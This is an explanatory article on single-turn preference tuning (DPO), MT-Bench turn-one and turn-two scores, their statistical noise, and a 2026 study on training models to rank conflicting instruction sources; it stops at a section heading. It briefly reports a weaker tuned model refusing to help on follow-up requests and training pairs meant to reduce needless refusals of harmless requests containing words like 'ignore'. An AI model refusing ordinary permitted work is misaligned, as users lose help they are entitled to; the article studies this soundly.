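# Single-turn preference tuning and follow-up revision requests

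## What are single-turn preference tuning and revision requests?

Single-turn preference tuning trains a chat model on pairs of better and worse answers to a single message, with no earlier conversation. A revision request is a message that asks the model to change an answer it has already given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn test questions that includes an example. In the first turn, the user asks for an engaging blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, with cultural experiences and must-see attractions. In the second, the user writes, "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A."

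The second message changes very little of the first request. One real answer to that request, described in judgement data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, covered the Polynesian Cultural Center, Hanauma Bay and Waimea Canyon. A good rewrite would still be a pleasant blog post about Hawaii that covers all three places. Only the first word of each sentence has to change, along with any grammar that depends on it, so "We spent the morning at Hanauma Bay" might become "At Hanauma Bay we spent the morning". A model can fail by returning the old post almost untouched, or by following the rule about the letter A but leaving out a place such as Waimea Canyon.

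In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Bolliger and Jäger suggested that preference tuning on single messages may teach a model to keep its first answer when the user asks for a change. To judge that suggestion, one has to know what the model receives in the second turn and what it received in training.

### How turn two reaches the model

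The words "your previous response" mean something to a chat model only because the software around it puts that response back into the input. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* documents the usual arrangement for the company's Claude models. By default the interface stores nothing between requests, so the developer sends the full conversation each time, adding the model's last answer and then the next user message. (A beta feature called message threads lets the interface keep the conversation, and the developer then sends only what is new.)

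Software next turns this list of messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and produces. As Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains, a template places markers around each message to show whether the user or the assistant wrote it. Many templates also add a final marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model might continue the user's message instead of replying. The markers vary, even between models tuned from the same base model, but the model always continues a single sequence.

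Let $x_1$ be the first request, $y_1$ the first answer and $x_2$ the follow-up. In turn one, the model produces $y_1$ from $x_1$ alone. In turn two, it produces a new answer $y_2$ from the joined sequence $(x_1, y_1, x_2)$. For the Hawaii item, the second-turn input therefore includes the whole finished blog post, and the model can copy from it or depart from it.

Anthropic notes that developers may write the earlier assistant messages themselves, so $y_1$ need not be the model's own work. Researchers can therefore run a follow-up test with own history, where each model revises its own answer, or with fixed history, where every model revises the same supplied answer. Bolliger and Jäger used own history, so their models did not all start turn two from the same text.

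### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Developers usually tune a chat model in two stages after pretraining it on a large body of text. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to reproduce example answers. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ after input $x$, SFT lowers $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* describes it as "supervised learning at its core". According to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, developers mask the user's messages so that the model learns to predict only the assistant's words, and they may train on the last answer in a conversation or on every answer. SFT can therefore teach revision if the examples include revisions.

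SFT shows the model only good answers, while preference tuning also shows it worse ones for comparison. Each training example is a preference pair, made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common way to collect these pairs, in which the SFT model produces two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller marks the better one. Such comparisons are often easier to gather than expert demonstrations, since a person who could not write a good post about Hawaii can still tell which of two posts is better.

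In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

### The DPO loss and one worked pair

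The derivation begins with an assumption about the labels. Suppose that each answer has a hidden quality score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The older method looks for a model that earns high scores while staying close to a reference model. The best such model has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ for some positive constant $\beta$, and divides by a total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues solved this relation for $r$, which expresses the score in terms of the model's own probabilities. The troublesome term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share their prompt, so $Z(x)$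 cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The result is the DPO loss. It is easiest to read in two steps, beginning with the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of an answer $y$:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss compares this change for the two answers in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\left(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\right)\right)\right]$$

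Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with adjustable weights $\theta$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken after SFT. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference, so the model moves little when $\beta$ is large.

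In this example, $x$ is the Hawaii request, $y_w$ is a lively post, $y_l$ is a dry list of sights, and $\beta = 0.1$. The log-probabilities below are invented and much smaller in magnitude than those of a real blog post. The reference model assigns a log-probability of −50 to the lively post and −48 to the dry list, so it slightly favours the rejected answer. The margin is $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$, the change in the chosen answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's.

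| State of the model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training (same as reference) | −50 | −48 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Later, chosen answer more likely | −47 | −53 | 8 | 0.371 |
| Later, both answers less likely | −52 | −60 | 10 | 0.313 |

In the middle row, the chosen answer has gained 3 and the rejected answer has lost 5, so the margin is 8. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.8, and $-\log \sigma(0.8)$ is 0.371. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that shrinks as the ordering improves, from 0.5 at the start to about 0.31 by the middle row. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can keep falling while the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was before. The bottom row illustrates this point, which Lambert makes in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training.

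With single-turn data, $x$ in this formula is one user message, so every probability in the loss has the form $\pi(y \mid x_1)$, the probability of a first answer given a first request. The loss does not include $\pi(y_2 \mid x_1, y_1, x_2)$, the probability of a rewrite given the first request, the first answer and the revision request. Although each pair contains two answers, $y_w$ and $y_l$, both respond to the first request, and neither serves as context for the other. A pair that trained revision directly would have $(x_1, y_1, x_2)$ as its prompt, a faithful rewrite as its chosen answer and, perhaps, the old post almost unchanged as its rejected answer.

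The single-turn restriction comes from the data, since the loss also works when $x$ is a whole conversation. Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a pair of candidate answers, but tested their dialogue models only on one-step exchanges. *TurnWise* (2026), a study of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn ability, reports that multi-turn conversations can help even when they make up less than 5% of the preference data.

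Single-turn tuning also changes the model's second-turn answers, because the same weights produce both turns. No term in the loss controls the direction of that change, and the single-turn pairs neither reward nor penalize revision. If training on them makes the model worse at revising, that is a side effect.

### Four kinds of follow-up

Not every second turn asks for a revision. Zheng and colleagues give another example that does, in which the user receives an explanation of fiscal and monetary policy and then asks for it again "like I'm five". As with the Hawaii rewrite, the first answer may have been perfectly good, but the user wants it in a different form.

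A third sample gives the function $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$. The follow-up asks for the $x$ at which $f(x) = 0$. This is a new question about the same function, not a request for revision, so keeping the first answer would do no harm. The first answer helps with the second, because $f(2) = 0$ means that $x = 2$ is a solution, and it is the only real one.

A correction is different again because it implies that something earlier was wrong. The mistake may be the model's, such as a slip in arithmetic, or the user's. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), a paper on training models for longer conversations, separates follow-ups that add information from those that correct a condition the user first stated wrongly. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes some models as "effective solvers but poor revisers" because they failed to use feedback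 on wrong answers. Those models had been trained with single-turn reinforcement learning, which rewards one answer per problem. This is related to preference tuning but is a different procedure, so the result applies to DPO only by analogy.

A user may also ask "are you sure?" without giving an instruction or any evidence. The proper response depends on whether the first answer was right. If it was, the model should keep it. Sticking to the first answer, which would spoil the Hawaii rewrite, is correct when a user merely doubts a correct sum.

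A model may therefore do well on one kind of follow-up and badly on another. Small differences in the follow-up can matter too. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests eight models in four domains, including in conversations where a change to the task is proposed and then accepted or rejected. Accuracy was 5.55 percentage points lower than on the original multi-turn task when the change was accepted, and 8.06 points lower when it was rejected. The larger loss is more surprising because a rejected proposal leaves the task unchanged. Accuracy also varied by domain. On code, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition, while accuracy fell more on databases, actions and mathematics.

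### A wider drop, a worse answer, and resistance

Three easily confused findings can suggest that preference tuning harms revision. The weakest is a wider turn drop. The turn drop is the mean turn-one score minus the mean turn-two score, where the scores usually come from a judge model, a language model that grades answers. It widens when first answers improve and second answers stay the same. For example, if a model scores 8.0 and then 6.5 before tuning, and 8.4 and then 6.5 after it, the drop grows from 1.5 to 1.9. Models with the same drop can also differ in how good their second answers are. Two of the models that Bolliger and Jäger tested have a drop of 1.238, but one averages 6.788 on turn two and the other 5.925.

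The claim that a model's second answer is worse is about its turn-two score. A worse answer matters more to a user, but it can have different causes. Bolliger and Jäger looked at responses from the weaker of those two models and found refusals to help, which do not preserve an earlier answer. Another model might rewrite every sentence about Hawaii, as asked, and produce nonsense.

Revision resistance means keeping all or most of the earlier answer when the user has asked for a change. Establishing it requires comparing the two answers directly, not just their scores. Overlap alone proves little, because a good Hawaii rewrite keeps the places and probably the order of the trip. Stronger evidence is that the second answer still contains what the user wanted changed, here sentences that open with "We" or "The". Even clear repetition need not come from preference tuning. In an example from Zheng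 and colleagues, LLaMA-13B, a base model with no fine-tuning, answered a question about central-bank bond purchases. When the follow-up asked how this affects daily life, the model began by repeating its first answer word for word.

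## How do turn-one and turn-two scores reveal a problem?

Comparing a model's two answers line by line takes time, so researchers usually look at scores first. Bolliger and Jäger took theirs from MT-Bench, the test that contains the Hawaii item. Such scores can show that a tuned model's follow-up answers have worsened relative to its opening answers. They do not show the cause, and with only 80 questions, an apparent loss of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

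### How MT-Bench scores a conversation

Zheng and colleagues wrote the questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences.

The tested model first answers the opening request. A judge model reads the request and the answer, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 to 10. Its instructions tell it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The tested model then answers the follow-up, with the earlier exchange in its input. The judge sees the whole conversation but scores only the second answer, again from 1 to 10.

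The judge needs the whole conversation because follow-ups often refer to earlier turns. Zheng and colleagues also tried giving the judge the two turns in separate prompts. In one comparison of two assistants, the user asked for ways to turn famous artworks into activities for children, and then for a concrete plan for "your second example". One assistant's second example was Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and it wrote a plan for that. GPT-4, the judge, took the second example from the other assistant's list, the *Mona Lisa*, and ruled against the correct plan. It made such mistakes much less often when it saw the complete conversations.

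The judge needs further help on questions that have right answers. On ten maths questions, each judged twice with the order of the competing answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. The failures fell to 6 when Zheng and colleagues told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when they gave it a reference answer. Bolliger and Jäger gave their judge, GPT-4o, reference answers written by GPT-4 for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and none for the other five categories. The reference for a second turn is a two-turn conversation, so a judge grading a revised program may be comparing it with the revision of a different program.

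The question writers fixed the follow-ups in advance, so they do not depend on the model's first answer. This makes the test easy to repeat, but it departs from real use. A user who spotted a mistake in the value of $f(2)$ would point it out, whereas the MT-Bench follow-up is a request for the root regardless. If the first explanation of fiscal policy was already simple enough for a child, the follow-up is still a request to explain it "like I'm five", and the best second answer may then differ little from the first.

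The usual headline figure is the mean of all 160 scores. In 2023 it ranged from 2.61 for LLaMA-13B to 8.99 for GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 at 7.94. Strong models now mostly score near the top of the scale, which *TurnWise* gives as one reason for building a new benchmark. Small models, such as the eight-billion-parameter ones that Bolliger and Jäger tuned, still have room to score higher. Their scores are not directly comparable with the 2023 figures, because Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

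### The turn drop and its change after tuning

Write $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the mean scores on the two turns. The turn drop is then

$$D = T_1 - T_2$$

On its own, $D$ reveals little about training, because models that nobody has tuned further also tend to score lower on turn two. The off-the-shelf model in Bolliger and Jäger's comparison has a drop of about one point. To learn what tuning did, one has to compare the drop before and after it:

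$$W = \left(T_1^{\text{after}} - T_1^{\text{before}}\right) - \left(T_2^{\text{after}} - T_2^{\text{before}}\right)$$

$W$ is the change in the turn-one score minus the change in the turn-two score. It is positive when the drop from turn one to turn two has widened and negative when it has narrowed. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, both changes must be measured from the SFT model where that tuning started, because a comparison with the original model would also include the effects of SFT.

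The scores in the following table are invented. Each row after the first shows one possible result of tuning the same model.

| Result of tuning | Turn one | Turn two | Drop | $W$ | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 7.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 | – | 7.2 |
| First answers improve | 8.2 | 6.6 | 1.6 | +0.4 | 7.4 |
| Second answers get worse | 7.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 | +0.4 | 7.0 |
| First improve, second get worse | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 | +0.4 | 7.2 |
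| Both improve, first answers more | 8.4 | 6.8 | 1.6 | +0.4 | 7.6 |
| First answers get worse | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 7.0 |

Four of the tuned models have exactly the same drop, but a user who often asks for rewrites would prefer the one that scores 6.8 on turn two to the one that scores 6.2. The last model has the smallest drop in the table only because its first answers got worse, so the small drop is not a reason to choose it.

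The overall mean does not distinguish these cases either. The model whose first answers improved by 0.2 and whose second answers fell by 0.2 kept its pre-tuning mean of 7.2, so a table of overall means would show no effect. Two other models share a mean of 7.0, although the drop widened in one and narrowed in the other. If $M$ is the overall mean and $D$ is the drop from turn one to turn two, then $T_1 = M + D/2$ and $T_2 = M - D/2$. A reader therefore needs either both $M$ and $D$ or the two turn scores.

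In 2023, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Vicuna-7B on complete user conversations, which averaged 2.9 turns, and another on only the first turn of each. The first-turn version scored 6.04 overall and the full-conversation version 6.00. These scores average both turns, so they are consistent with single-turn SFT doing no harm to follow-ups, but also with it raising the turn-one score and lowering the turn-two score by about the same amount.

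### Other reasons for a wider drop

Even when a report gives both turn scores, a positive $W$ has several possible explanations besides resistance to revision. One is that the second task may be harder. In the maths item, a model finds $f(2)$ by substituting a number, but to solve $f(x) = 0$ it has to factor a cubic. A model could do worse on the second task even if it came first.

Because the questions are the same before and after tuning, a fixed difference in difficulty between the turns cancels out of $W$, but an uneven effect of tuning does not. For example, preference pairs built from everyday requests might help a model write a travel post without helping it begin every sentence with the letter A. The turn-one score would then rise more than the turn-two score for reasons unrelated to the earlier conversation. *TurnWise* raises a related objection, that many conversational benchmarks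 do not separate weakness in conversation from weakness at the task. Tests that pose the same final request with and without an earlier exchange can separate the two.

Scoring turn two on a model's own history creates another difficulty, because the first answer becomes part of the second task. A model that wrongly computes $f(2) = 4$ loses its best clue that $x = 2$ is a root. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model averages 7 on turn two after a sound first answer and 4 after a faulty one, and that 20% of its first answers are faulty. Its turn-two mean is $0.8 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 4 = 6.4$. If tuning raises the share of faulty first answers to 30%, the mean falls to 6.1, even though the model still averages 7 after sound answers and 4 after faulty ones.

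A better first answer can also make the follow-up harder. If tuning makes the Hawaii post longer and more detailed, the model has more sentences to rewrite and more places to keep. Fixed history removes both effects, though the quality of the supplied answer still matters. *TurnWise* reports that when a weaker model wrote the earlier answers, absolute scores changed but the ranking of the tested models mostly stayed the same. Fixed history would also miss the problem in a model that keeps too much of its own text but revises other text without trouble. Giving the tuned and untuned models each other's first answers, as well as their own, would help separate a change in the history from a change in how the model uses it.

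Most of the 80 follow-ups may not test revision. Some pose new problems, such as the one about $f$, and others build on the first answer without changing it, such as the request for a plan based on the second artwork. Suppose that 20 of the 80 are pure revision requests, and that tuning lowers the model's score by a full point on each of them and nowhere else. The turn-two mean then falls by only 0.25. Conversely, a model that has become worse at new problems will have a lower turn-two mean even if it revises as well as ever.

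The judge may also treat the two turns differently. Zheng and colleagues tested for a preference for long answers by padding 23 answers that contained numbered lists with reworded copies of those lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. If preference tuning makes answers longer, a judge with this bias will reward the extra length in opening answers, but will have less of it to reward when the follow-up asks for something brief. A wrong answer can also mislead the judge. GPT-4 sometimes endorsed a wrong answer to a problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. On turn two the judge also reads the model's first answer, so an early error might sway its judgment or lower the model's score on both turns.

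GPT-4 ranked second answers about as well as first ones, which is some reassurance. Leaving out ties, its single-answer scores matched human preferences in 85% of first-turn comparisons and 84% of second-turn comparisons, while two humans agreed with each other in 81% and 82%. But the people in that study compared two models' answers to the same request, never a first answer with a second. Their votes therefore support using GPT-4 to rank models within a turn, but do not show that a 7 means the same quality on both turns. Reading the drop in scores as a drop in quality requires that assumption.

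The scale's maximum of 10 distorts the drop in the opposite direction. If a strong model scores 9.5 on turn one and 8.5 on turn two, and tuning improves both kinds of answer by what would be a full point, turn two can rise to 9.5 but turn one can rise only to 10. The drop then narrows from 1.0 to 0.5, even though follow-ups improved no more than first answers. The same limit affects weaker models on individual questions, because a model that averages 8 may already score 9 or 10 on many of them. The scale can therefore hide part of a real widening, so a stable drop near the maximum is poor evidence that tuning did no harm.

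### How large a change can 80 questions detect?

All of these explanations depend on the measured change being real, but a different set of 80 questions would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. The standard error estimates how far the sample's mean is likely to be from the pool's mean. It equals the standard deviation of the per-question values divided by the square root of the number of questions.

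For the turn drop, the value for each question is its turn-one score minus its turn-two score. Zheng and colleagues do not report how much this difference varies between questions, and Bolliger and Jäger give their means without error bars, so the calculation has to rest on an assumption. Take a standard deviation of 2.5 points. That would follow, for example, if scores on each turn had a standard deviation of 2.2 and a correlation of 0.35 across questions. The standard error of one model's drop is then

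$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 0.28$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 0.55 points, either way, so a measured drop of 1.5 points would be compatible with true drops from about 0.95 to 2.05 points.

$W$ is the difference between two drops, each with a standard error of 0.28. If the errors are independent, the standard error of $W$ is $\sqrt{0.28^2 + 0.28^2} \approx 0.40$, and the 95% interval extends nearly 0.8 points either way. The change of 0.4 in the invented table is one standard error from zero, so a researcher who found it could not rule out chance.

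The overall mean is less noisy than the drop, because averaging two scores reduces noise while subtracting one from the other does not. With the same assumed spread and correlation, the standard error of one model's overall mean is about 0.20. Bolliger and Jäger judged a gap of 0.243 between two overall means to be "well inside the noise floor" for 80 questions and a single judge. A gap of that size between two drops is therefore even weaker evidence of a real difference.

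The calculation can also run backwards, from the change one hopes to detect to the number of questions needed. Let $\delta$ be the true change in the drop and $s$ the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two models' drops. For an 80% chance of obtaining a result that is significant at the usual 5% level, the number of questions is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

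The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. If the two drops are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2.5, then $s = \sqrt{2} \times 2.5$, or about 3.5. Detecting a change of 0.3 would then require about 1,070 questions, more than 13 times as many as MT-Bench contains.

Looking only at revision requests helps somewhat. In the earlier example with 20 such requests, a one-point loss on them would shrink to 0.25 when averaged over the full test, well below the standard error of about 0.40. Among the 20 alone, the loss is the full point but the standard error grows to $3.5/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.78$, so the signal is clearer but still too weak to rely on.

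### Pairing and repeated runs

The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic. Both models answer the same questions, and a follow-up that is unusually hard for one is likely to be hard for the other. If a researcher subtracts one model's drop from the other's on each question before averaging, that shared difficulty cancels. Writing $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the two models' drops on a question, the variance of the difference is

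$$\operatorname{Var}(d_A - d_B) = \operatorname{Var}(d_A) + \operatorname{Var}(d_B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(d_A, d_B)$$

The final term, the covariance, is positive when the two models' drops tend to be large on the same questions. The unpaired calculation leaves it out. The next table keeps the assumed standard deviation of 2.5 for each model and varies the correlation between their drops.

| Correlation between drops | Standard deviation of difference | Change detectable with 80 questions | Questions needed to detect 0.3 |
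|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1,070 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 550 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 220 |

"Detectable" again means an 80% chance of a significant result. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even between unrelated models, and a tuned model and its starting point should have more in common. But a drop is the difference between two scores. Subtracting them removes some of the difficulty that the models share and leaves the noise of both answers, so drops may be less correlated than scores. Pairing also requires the score for each question, so a reader with only four published means cannot do it.

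Some of the noise arises because a chat model usually picks its words partly at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs of each question reduces the noise from random word choice. Suppose half the variance of the drop, 3.1 of 6.25, comes from differences between runs. With four runs per question, that part shrinks to about 0.8, and the standard error of the drop over 80 questions falls from 0.28 to 0.22. When the second turn builds on the model's own first answer, each run has to repeat the whole conversation, because a new first answer changes the second task.

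The four runs reuse the same 80 questions, so treating the results as 320 independent questions would give a standard error of 0.14, which is far too small. Miller found that on a reading test in which many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by ignoring that grouping. He also advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to make scores steadier, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

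A direct check is to test one model twice and compute $W$ between the two runs, where the true change is zero. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a same-model comparison in its method. It also cites Messing's finding that typical test pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

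Adding more questions or repeating answers cannot account for chance in the training itself. If a developer tunes the same model on the same pairs with a different random seed, details such as the order of the examples change, producing a slightly different model with its own turn scores. A small standard error can therefore show that one tuned model's score drops more from turn one to turn two than its starting model's does, but a researcher would need several training runs for each method to attribute the larger drop to the method.

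## What did the study that proposed revision resistance find?

Bolliger and Jäger found that the turn drop grew from about 1.0 point in the original model to almost 1.8 points in two of the models they tuned. They suggested that preference tuning had trained the models to keep their first answers. Their scores only weakly support that explanation. More than half of the increase appeared after SFT, before any training on preference pairs, and ordinary DPO then raised the average score on both turns.

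### Training a model to rank its instructions

The June 2026 study was mainly about conflicting instructions. A chat model inside a product can receive text from five sources: the company that provides the model, the developer of the application, the user's saved settings, the user's message, and documents or search results that software fetches. Bolliger and Jäger wanted a model that ranks the sources in that order and follows the higher one when two conflict. They began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for chat.

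Their SFT stage used about 10,000 examples. The sources agree in roughly 7,000 of these, some sources are missing in 2,000, and 1,000 contain an easy conflict. The material came from Alpaca Cleaned and Dolly 15K, two public collections of instructions with answers, so each example contains one user message and one answer.

The next training stage was DPO on about 8,700 preference pairs. In one type of pair, the user's saved settings specify JSON, a structured data format, while the message itself calls for plain text. Settings outrank the message, so the chosen answer is in JSON and the rejected answer is in plain text. Bolliger and Jäger took the plain-text answer from the dataset and had GPT-4o-mini reformat it as JSON. Although the chosen answer is a rewrite of the rejected one, the pair does not train revision, because the prompt contains neither the old answer nor a request to change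 it.

They also added about 2,000 pairs to discourage needless refusals. In each pair, the request is harmless but contains a word such as "forget" or "ignore", the chosen answer helps, and the rejected answer declines.

Both stages used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's original weights and trains small additions to them. Bolliger and Jäger also added 12 tokens that mark where each source's text and the model's response begin and end, and segment embeddings, learned vectors that label every token with its source. They ran DPO in three rounds, starting with conflicts between sources far apart in rank and adding closer ones later. After each round, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss became the starting point and reference model for the next. The constant $\beta$ therefore kept the model near the previous round's result, so the final model could drift further from the SFT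 model than it normally would with one fixed reference.

Three of the resulting models differ only in their margin offset, an amount that makes the loss demand a larger preference for the chosen answer. If $m$ is the margin for a pair and $\delta$ is the offset, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta m - \delta)$$

Plain DPO sets $\delta$ to zero. In the linear version, $\delta$ is 0.3 times the number of ranks between the two conflicting sources, so it runs from 0.3 to 1.2. The bilateral version multiplies this by the number of ranks below the source that should win, which raises the maximum to 4.8. In the earlier worked pair, a margin of 8 with $\beta = 0.1$ gave a loss of 0.371. With $\delta = 1.2$, the same margin gives a loss of 0.913, so training pushes the two answers apart for longer.

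### The scores and the proposed explanation

Bolliger and Jäger ran MT-Bench to check that the training had not damaged the model's general usefulness. They switched off the segment embeddings and used Llama's ordinary chat format, without the 12 added tokens. GPT-4o was the judge, and each model worked from its own conversation history. They tested the original model, a baseline with the 12 extra tokens in its vocabulary but no further training, and two variants of the linear model. One variant has no segment embeddings, and the other merges the three highest-ranked sources into one.

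| Model | Turn one | Turn two | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.875 | 6.838 | 1.037 |
| Baseline (12 tokens added, no training) | 8.025 | 6.788 | 1.238 |
| SFT | 7.963 | 6.513 | 1.450 |
| Plain DPO | 8.100 | 6.625 | 1.475 |
| DPO, linear offset | 8.000 | 6.225 | 1.775 |
| DPO, bilateral offset | 8.300 | 6.550 | 1.750 |
| Linear offset, three ranks | 7.975 | 6.563 | 1.413 |
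| Linear offset, no segment embeddings | 7.163 | 5.925 | 1.238 |

Every model except the one without segment embeddings stayed within 0.25 of the original on the overall mean, and Bolliger and Jäger concluded that general usefulness had been preserved. However, they identified a drawback in the last column. They wrote that the "likely mechanism" is that DPO, by pushing the chosen answer well above the rejected one, trains the model to "commit to its turn-1 position" and resist revising it. They noted that this habit would hurt performance on MT-Bench follow-ups, which often ask for the same content in a new form. They also wrote that single-turn training data had "plausibly amplified" the problem for the bilateral model.

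"Likely" and "plausibly" are appropriate because no experiment tested the explanation, which is an interpretation of the drops in this table.

### Changes at each stage of training

The models were built in sequence, so subtracting one row from another shows roughly what each stage did. The turn-by-turn changes below are calculated from the means Bolliger and Jäger published and do not appear in their paper.

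| Step | Change in turn one | Change in turn two | Change in drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original to baseline | +0.150 | −0.050 | +0.200 |
| Baseline to SFT | −0.062 | −0.275 | +0.213 |
| SFT to plain DPO | +0.137 | +0.112 | +0.025 |
| SFT to linear offset | +0.037 | −0.288 | +0.325 |
| SFT to bilateral offset | +0.337 | +0.037 | +0.300 |

Each mean covers 80 answers, so a change of 0.0125 in the mean equals one point on one answer. The turn-two mean fell by 0.275 during SFT, which amounts to 22 points across the 80 follow-ups.

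That fall matters most for the proposed explanation because SFT has no rejected answers, so the contrast between chosen and rejected answers could not have caused it. The turn-two score fell almost as much during SFT as it later did with the linear offset. Measured from the original model, the drop had grown by 0.413 after SFT, which is 56% of the total growth for the linear model and 94% for plain DPO. Single-turn training could still have caused this part of the growth, since the SFT examples were also single-turn.

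The SFT loss may have other causes. On a different test, which used the special tokens, the SFT model gave extremely short answers, and Bolliger and Jäger set aside 1,064 of 1,500 as too short to be substantive. If some of that terseness carried over to ordinary chat, it might have hurt follow-ups that needed a full rewrite. But it would need to have hurt them more than opening requests, because the turn-one mean barely changed.

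Plain DPO is the most direct test of the claim that preference tuning harms revision, and its results count against the claim. Over 80 questions, second answers gained 9 points in total and first answers gained 11. The drop from first to second answers therefore widened by only 2 points, which one answer could account for. The mean gives no reason to think the model became more reluctant to revise, though it would not reveal this if the model also improved at other follow-ups.

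The bilateral model has nearly the same drop as the linear one, but for a different reason. Its first answers gained 27 points over the SFT model's, while its second answers gained only 3. Averaged over both turns, its score rose by 0.80 on mathematics and 0.85 on coding, while the other six categories together lost slightly. Bolliger and Jäger do not split the categories by turn, so it is likely but not certain that the better first answers were mainly in mathematics and coding. If so, much of the wider drop came from the model getting better at solving problems.

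A defender of the explanation could reply that second answers should have improved too, since they had better first answers to build on, so a flat turn-two score hides a loss. This is somewhat convincing for follow-ups that continue a calculation, but less so for rewrites, where a better draft also gives the model more to make worse. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) reports such a pattern for GPT-4.1, which tended to lose more in a full rewrite when the previous version of its research report had scored well (a correlation of −0.50). Some of that correlation may be due to chance, because a draft that scored high by luck will tend to score lower next time whatever the model does.

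Of the three models that differ only in their offset, just the linear one clearly got worse on turn two after SFT. Its second-answer score fell by 23 points, while its first-answer score rose by 3. Over both turns, its losses were largest in extraction (0.85), where the task is to pull information out of a supplied text, followed by roleplay (0.55) and writing (0.30). Plain DPO lost even more on extraction (0.90), although its mean turn-two score rose, so the extraction loss is not specific to the linear model.

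In the writing category, which includes the Hawaii rewrite, the SFT model averaged 8.30, plain DPO 8.45 and the bilateral version 8.30. Each category has only ten questions, and the averages combine both turns. Still, a general reluctance to rewrite would be most likely to show up here, and neither of these two DPO models scored lower than SFT. The linear model and its three-rank variant did, at 8.00 each, as did the variant without segment embeddings, at 7.45.

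The linear model's loss is less persuasive because its three-rank variant had no such loss. That variant also trained on single-turn preference pairs with a linear offset, although Bolliger and Jäger removed the pairs that compared the merged sources with one another, about 17% of the training set. It scored 0.05 above the SFT model on turn two, and its drop was slightly smaller than the SFT model's. These two results show that a linear offset on single-turn pairs does not reliably widen the drop, though whether a larger offset makes revision worse is a separate question.

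### Chance differences between near-identical models

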